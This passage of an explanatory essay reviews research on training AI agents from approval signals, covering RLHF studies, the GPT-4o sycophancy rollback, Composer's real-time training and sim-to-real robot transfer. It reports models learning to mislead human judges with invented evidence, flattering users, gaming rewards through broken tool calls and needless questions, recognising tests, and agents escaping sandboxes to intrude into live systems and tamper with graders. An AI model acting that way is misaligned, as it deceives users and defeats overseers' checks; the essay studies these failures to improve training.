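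A later experiment tested whether approval from simulated users carries over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose one message from each pair, and the models learned from the chosen messages. Another model then checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. After training, problems increased in nine out of ten combinations of model and problem type.

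In the sales task, El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches that one of the models wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. The techniques that won over the simulated customers therefore also worked on people to some extent. But the share of this model's pitches with false claims rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, so false claims can't account for most of the preference.

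### People who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on approximations of human approval and then asked people whether the models' answers were correct. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own tests.

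The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of answers to this kind of question. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | Wrong answers that people accepted, after training |
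|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the share of correct answers, but the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on their tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

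When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem was the reward, not the training algorithm.

However, the study has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reading model saw only roughly the first 482 tokens of each story. In about 87 per cent of cases, that wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the model could learn little except how to persuade.

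Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full stories for both models, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the gaming disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved and the gaming didn't return. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the original model or the way it reasoned must also have contributed to the gaming.

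In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team argues that shortened texts are common in practice and that real judges don't have time to check long documents. That is true of many judges, but a developer would normally give the model being trained enough text to answer the question. The study is therefore good evidence that a model whose judge can't check its answers can mislead people, but not that ordinary training usually produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. They would be somewhat surprised if shortened texts explained most of the programming result.

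The critics accept that feedback gaming exists, and they point out that user feedback has already caused it in a released product. One of them, Carroll, co-led the experiments with simulated users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

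The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates these effects. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but we don't know how much.

OpenAI's automatic tests before the release looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. Such user trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, a test that counts approval will make the flattery look like an improvement.

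OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI still finds the signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both views are compatible with using complaints to find conversations that people should inspect, without rewarding the model for avoiding complaints.

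Meta's training on hearts had a milder side effect of the same kind. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version trained with a high heart weight sometimes said goodbye in reply to gibberish. The researchers saw no such gaming in the version with a moderate heart weight, but its share of messages with "bye" also rose, from 0.72 to 2 per cent. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

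Lowering the weight on hearts limited the problem. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would reduce the reward for a needless goodbye, but they haven't tested this.

### Rating the advice after its consequences

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But consequences take time to appear, and developers can't let people miss a show just to get a better rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. Once the customer decides, software predicts what happens next, and the judge gives feedback after that.

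In the theatre ticket example, the software would keep running until the evening of the show, when the box office has no record of the booking. This raises q to 1 in the earlier calculation, so the false report no longer earns any approval.

The software predicts the result of the customer's decision from the facts and the decision itself, without seeing what the agent said. A false claim can still influence the decision, but it can't make the predicted result of that decision look any better. The prediction therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Errors in the simulation may teach the agent something wrong, but they don't reward it for misleading the customer.

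Liang and colleagues tested the idea with an assistant that advised customers on products whose features only the assistant could see. A language model acted as the customer and chose the better of two conversations, so the feedback was a comparison and not a thumbs up or down. The researchers measured the real benefit to the customer as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature;
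- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

When the simulated customer judged the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer required, although none of the available models did. Hindsight training raised both satisfaction and benefit, and the assistant told the truth about the televisions.

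The team then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two trained assistants.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a trial like the one before the GPT-4o release would not have distinguished a good assistant from a harmful one. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies because it comes from people and measures how well the assistant served them.

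The task was easy to judge in hindsight, though, because the researchers told participants which feature they needed, and a single fact determined whether the purchase succeeded. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating. The same would be true of someone the booking assistant had talked out of a trip, unless the simulation also revealed that the tool had failed or showed the trip they could have had.

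### Showing the judge more

For the theatre tickets, a simpler fix is to show the customer the tool's reply next to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Chandna and colleagues' experiment supports this, because accuracy improved much more when the model and its judge had all the information. But access to the information isn't always enough. The people in Wen and colleagues' reading task had the passage and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers, because they had only three minutes to check. The filter in the booking environment had the whole record and still missed the discouraging remarks.

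A developer could compare many conversations to find behaviour that a judge misses in a single one. Suppose the assistant questions the customer's plans in 40 per cent of conversations after a tool failure but in only 2 per cent after a successful search. Each remark about the weather looks innocent, but the difference shows that the assistant is responding to the error. This is easy to test in a simulator, where the developer can replay the same request with a working tool and a broken one and compare the replies.

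## Moving from the simulator to real users

A policy can win approval in almost every simulated episode and still fail its first real users. After release, the environment may react differently, mistakes have real consequences, and new kinds of people use the system, with their own reasons for giving feedback. The trainer judged the policy under simulated conditions, so any of these changes can make some of those judgments wrong.

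### Robots that leave the simulator

Robot arms offer the clearest measurements of how a change in dynamics affects a policy, because researchers can run the same policy in simulation and on a real arm. *SENIOR* (2025) compares six methods that learn from a judge's choices between two clips, with an oracle as the judge in the main simulated tests. The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match their real set-up, trained new policies for four tasks and tried the best policy from each method 20 times on a real arm, without further training. The table shows success rates for their own method and for PEBBLE, an earlier one.

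| Task | PEBBLE, simulated | PEBBLE, real | SENIOR, simulated | SENIOR, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 95% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Close a door | 95% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a box | 80% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Close a box | 50% | 10% | 100% | 60% |

SENIOR lost much less performance in the move from simulation to the real world, but this was hard to predict from the simulated scores. Four of the six methods opened the simulated door every time, but opened the real door in 30, 40, 40 and 85 per cent of attempts. Once a policy succeeds in every simulated run, you can't tell from its score how close it is to failing, for example how much camera noise it can tolerate.

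*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) used human judgements much closer to a plain yes or no. Its world model generated 400 runs per task for a robot arm, people marked the runs as successes or failures, and the policy then learned to imitate 25 to 50 of the successes. The policy's success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent. These figures don't measure how much performance a policy loses when it moves from the world model to a real robot. Guo and colleagues also ran three existing policies in the world model and on a real arm. The world model predicted well how often a policy followed its instructions, but underestimated how often it completed the task. One likely reason is that the real robot often tried again after a failed attempt, which the world model sometimes didn't reproduce.

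In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) collected 500 human labels in under 40 minutes, used them to train a navigation policy in simulation, and then ran the policy on a real four-legged robot. They describe the real runs but give no success rate. Each label indicated how the action should have changed, such as "more to the left". In simulated navigation tests with an oracle, yes-or-no style scores needed almost ten times as many labels as this directional feedback to reach the same performance.

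Moving a policy straight from simulation to hardware can also fail almost completely. In *SimEX* (2026), a robot that went directly from simulation to stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. A method that also used five physical trials per task, or about ten minutes of robot time, to correct what the robot had learned succeeded in 26 of 30. The robots didn't learn from human approval, but a policy that did would face the same friction and slippery plates.

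A simulator can also underestimate how well a policy will work in the real world. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a policy that stacked dishes in 100 per cent of real trials but only 34 per cent of simulated ones. A developer who relied on that simulator would have rejected a policy that worked.

### When mistakes start to count

A plain no doesn't separate a disaster from a minor annoyance. In a simulator this does little harm, but after release the difference matters.

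Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse an extreme version of this change. Many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and only copies that choose what the environment currently rewards survive to produce new ones. In a sandbox that rewards nothing but completion, the best policy is to complete the task every time. Suppose the outside world rewards completion 80 per cent of the time and good conduct 20 per cent of the time. The policy from the sandbox is then wiped out the first time conduct counts, because every copy makes the same mistake at once. If a share f of the copies completes the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

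0.8 × log f + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

which is largest at f = 0.8. A single copy that follows this mixture makes the rewarded choice only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, less than the 80 per cent it would get by always completing the task, but the population survives.

The model is abstract, and Brennan and colleagues tested it only with small neural networks. But it does capture the fact that every customer of released software gets the same policy, so a mistake in that policy can affect all of them at once. This rarely happens with a human workforce, because people's habits vary.

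Agents may also act outside the sandbox. Brennan and colleagues recount an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 that gave each of about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task in its own isolated environment. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach and used it to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour, so the case isn't evidence about training on human approval, but it does show that developers need to test whether a sandbox contains an agent's actions.

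### Other people, with other reasons to answer

A policy's approval rate can fall after release because the mix of users is different, even if its behaviour towards each kind of user stays the same. Suppose a booking assistant satisfies 95 per cent of customers who state their wishes clearly and 50 per cent of those who don't. If nine out of ten simulated customers are clear but only six out of ten real ones are, its approval rate falls from 90.5 per cent in simulation to 77 per cent after release. The tau-bench studies found such differences between groups of real customers who spoke different dialects.

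People also move and react in ways that a simulator leaves out. *GenPHRI* (2026) describes a care robot that learned in simulation to scratch a person's arm. The robot completed 92 per cent of the task when simulated people moved, but 63 per cent when real participants moved their arms as instructed. Patients who move without instructions may well be harder to predict.

The reasons for answering also change, since trainers answer because it is their job, while users may press a button out of annoyance, delight or politeness. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual factory, volunteered answers were less positive than prompted ones, even though the robot followed the same policy. So if approval falls after release, a developer who trained on prompted answers can't tell from the drop alone whether the robot has become worse. If the developer then trains on the volunteered answers, the agent may learn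 what prompts people to press the button, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye.

### An early success with real users

Some policies trained in simulation still work with real users. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, trained a system that helps drivers find music. It had to decide when to stop asking questions and present the results, and whether to read them aloud or show them on a screen.

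No such system existed yet, so the researchers had six people secretly play its part in conversations with 21 participants in a driving simulator. They used the recordings to build simulated users, and the participants' questionnaires to build a reward. The reward used task completion, conversation length and how well the system presented the results to predict how easy people would find the task. The researchers trained one policy by trial and error with the simulated users, and another to imitate the average behaviour of the six operators. Seventeen new participants then tried both policies in 204 conversations.

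| | Imitation, simulated users | Imitation, real users | Trial and error, simulated users | Trial and error, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Average number of items on screen | 61 | 52 | 11 | 9 |
| Average reward | −1,741 | −628 | 44 | 38 |

The policy trained by trial and error performed about as well with people as in simulation, and none of the three differences between the two settings was significant. People also rated it about 10 per cent higher than the imitation policy. The imitation policy's conversations, however, were much shorter with real users than in simulation. Real people tended to begin with the most specific detail they had, such as a song title, while simulated users mostly waited for the system to ask. The imitation policy asked more questions, so its results depended more on how users answered them. This suggests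 that a policy transfers better if it relies less on behaviour the simulator gets wrong.

The test with real users was somewhat easier than normal use because participants worked on set tasks and typed their requests, which removed speech recognition errors. Seventeen people are also too few to rule out a moderate difference between simulated and real results. The reward came from detailed questionnaires, so the study doesn't show that a simulator built around yes-or-no answers would work as well.

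### Checks before release

Developers who test a finished policy in a simulator need to know whether its scores predict performance on the real system. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on both a cheap robot arm and a detailed simulation of it, with some objects the policies had never seen. The simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but ranked the five in the correct order, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing. For tasks with soft objects, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates.

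A simulator can help a developer choose between policies, but estimating how often the chosen policy will fail requires a trial on the real system. The simulator's ranking of policies may also hold only for the set-up where someone has checked it. Hickok notes that the rankings from SIMPLER, a well-known simulator for comparing policies, agreed only weakly with real rankings in a later test with new robot trials.

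Tests of reasonable size can easily miss rare failures. If a policy completes n independent runs without a serious failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such runs, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, or 300 failures a day in a service that handles 100,000 tasks a day. A simulator makes it easy to increase n, but the calculation assumes that the test cases resemble what real users will do.

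It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of the code-editor company Cursor says that training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that this model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

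### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people who train an agent can judge if it has improved. The study had 280 online participants. The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls worth different numbers of points, and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected actions they disagreed with. The software then offered the policy that best matched their corrections so far, chosen from a small ready-made set.

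Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw them on the grid they had just corrected, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group received each update automatically. In that group, updates improved the score on the corrected grid 74 per cent of the time but the average score across 18 grids only 65 per cent of the time, so feedback often failed to improve the policy overall.

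When an update had made the policy worse across the 18 grids, people made the right choice only 42.0 per cent of the time if they saw the corrected grid again, which is worse than chance, and 72.7 per cent if they saw the grid with the greatest contrast. Solomon and colleagues had told everyone that updates could do harm, but many people still seem to have assumed that their corrections had helped. Seeing the corrected grid again probably encouraged this assumption, because the agent might have fixed the mistake they had pointed out while getting worse elsewhere.

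People who saw the same grid again also rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback. A developer who asked trainers which demonstration they found more helpful might therefore choose the one that hides harmful updates.

The better demonstration used the grid with the greatest contrast, which the software found using each policy's true score. A developer who relies on human approval doesn't have those scores, but could look for situations where the two policies act most differently and ask people to judge the actions. This study didn't test that approach. Its participants also corrected actions instead of answering yes or no, so the exact percentages may not apply to yes-or-no feedback.

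### Eleven rounds of live answers

Training can continue after release. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) let an agent learn from the people it worked with. In their game, CerealBar, a human leader and an agent collect sets of cards in a simulated three-dimensional world. The leader types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent carries them out. The agent started with a policy that imitated human players. After each round of games, the researchers trained a new policy on all the feedback so far and released it for the next round.

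The software moves each button press back by 0.2 seconds to allow for reaction time, and assigns it to the action under way at that moment. An action with more positive than negative presses gets a reward r of 1, and one with more negative presses gets −1. If an action has no feedback, it usually takes the reward of the next action that has some, up to eight steps later. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63 to 82 per cent, and about 7 per cent of the rewards were wrong with or without this step. As in TAMER, the discount factor is 0. The update is

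θ ← θ + α × c × r × ∇log π(a | s)

c = min(1, current probability of the action / its probability when the user answered)

The factor c matters most for negative feedback. If the agent took an action with probability 0.4 when the user objected, and training has since lowered that probability to 0.04, then c is 0.1 and the old complaint has little further effect. Without c, the push away from the action would grow as the action became rarer, and training could become unstable.

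Over 11 rounds, players gave 46,573 instructions, and the share that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent. Some of this improvement came from the players, who learned what the agent could understand and gave fewer instructions that involved several cards. To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi had players work with either the first or the last agent, without telling them which. The first agent carried out 70.4 per cent of instructions correctly and the last 83.6 per cent, so players' adaptation explains roughly a fifth of the gain. A developer who only compares success rates before and after an update would credit the agent with the whole gain.

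A second experiment compared several versions of the method over five rounds. The version that ignored negative feedback learned more slowly and got 76.8 per cent of instructions correct in the fourth round, against 81.0 per cent for the full method. An agent that started with about a quarter of the human examples improved faster than the others, from 34.8 to 64.2 per cent, but players rated only 2 per cent of their first games with it positively.

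This is the most direct evidence that an agent can keep learning from live yes-or-no answers. However, the players were paid crowdworkers who knew their answers would train the agent, and a better agent helped them score more points. Customers have less reason to answer as often, and fewer would tolerate the weak starting agent.

### Training on customers' responses

Some companies now train on the behaviour of ordinary customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. Software derives rewards from users' interactions with the model, so users don't need to give an explicit yes or no. Cursor then updates the model, runs it on a set of standard tests, and releases it if its scores haven't dropped significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all of the data comes from the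 version being trained.

Cursor chose this approach because the person is the hardest part of the environment to simulate. Software can copy a programmer's computer very accurately, but simulating the programmer introduces errors. In a randomised test on customers, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor gives no margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these small gains are.

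The account also describes two cases in which Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. At first, the software discarded any example with an incorrect tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no negative reward for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

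Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users want their work done and will object. That is plausible when users can see the failure. But Cursor noticed the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and each question may have looked reasonable to the user who received it. The failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulations and the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update also suggest that users don't reliably catch such problems.

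### One piece of feedback per task

A user usually judges a piece of work once and moves on, so methods such as GRPO have no other attempts to compare it with. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the agent practise afterwards. The software saves a copy of the files and tools as they were when the task arrived. When the computer is idle, the agent tries the task several more times in such copies and grades its attempts against a list of criteria based on the user's one response. It then learns by comparing these attempts.

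The comparison excludes the user's score because the agent may score attempts on a different scale. Suppose the user gives the original attempt 0.6, the agent gives three new attempts 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the agent's scores are generally 0.2 too high. On the user's scale, the new attempts deserve 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the original is average. Comparing all four scores without correcting for this difference would wrongly rank the original last.

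In tests with two small language models, this method improved performance more than the alternatives, both during the stream of tasks and on new ones. The users were simulated, despite the word "deployment" in the title. A language model with a hidden list of criteria gave each piece of work a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment. This feedback carries much more information than a thumbs down and is more consistent than real users' feedback would be. Tan and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for practising in saved copies, but not yet for learning from one yes or no per task from real people. The method also can't fully replay tasks that involve other people, since a saved copy of a mailbox doesn't include the replies recipients would have sent to new emails.

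### Before release or after it

Training before release is safer because the agent's early mistakes don't affect anyone outside the simulator. A weak starting agent made the game dull for players in CerealBar, but in a care home or a bank it could cause an injury or a lost payment. Once an agent rarely makes serious mistakes, this advantage shrinks, and a growing share of the remaining faults are ones the simulator doesn't reproduce.

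The cost of collecting feedback depends on the number of users. Suhr and Artzi's 11 rounds cost $15,944, or about 34 cents per instruction. Customers' responses cost nothing extra to produce, but they are noisy, and Cursor uses billions of tokens of interaction for each update. Meta's users left hearts on one in a thousand messages. At that rate, a smaller service with 10,000 messages a day would need 100 days to collect 1,000 reactions. Simulated feedback is the cheapest per answer, but a developer still has to pay people to check that it resembles real feedback.

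Live training is more realistic than simulation because it uses the actual tasks and people. But users may approve of behavior that doesn't serve them well, and frequent updates leave little time to notice this. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, feedback gaming appeared within a few rounds. If it developed as quickly in a system with five-hour rounds, it could reach customers within a day or so.

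For most agents, it seems best to do the bulk of the training before release, test a fixed version with a few real users, and only then let the agent learn from live feedback. Updates should be slow enough for people to inspect each change, unless mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Throughout, developers can use the simulator to reconstruct a situation that led to a complaint, test whether an update fixes the problem, and add the situation to the checks for every later version.
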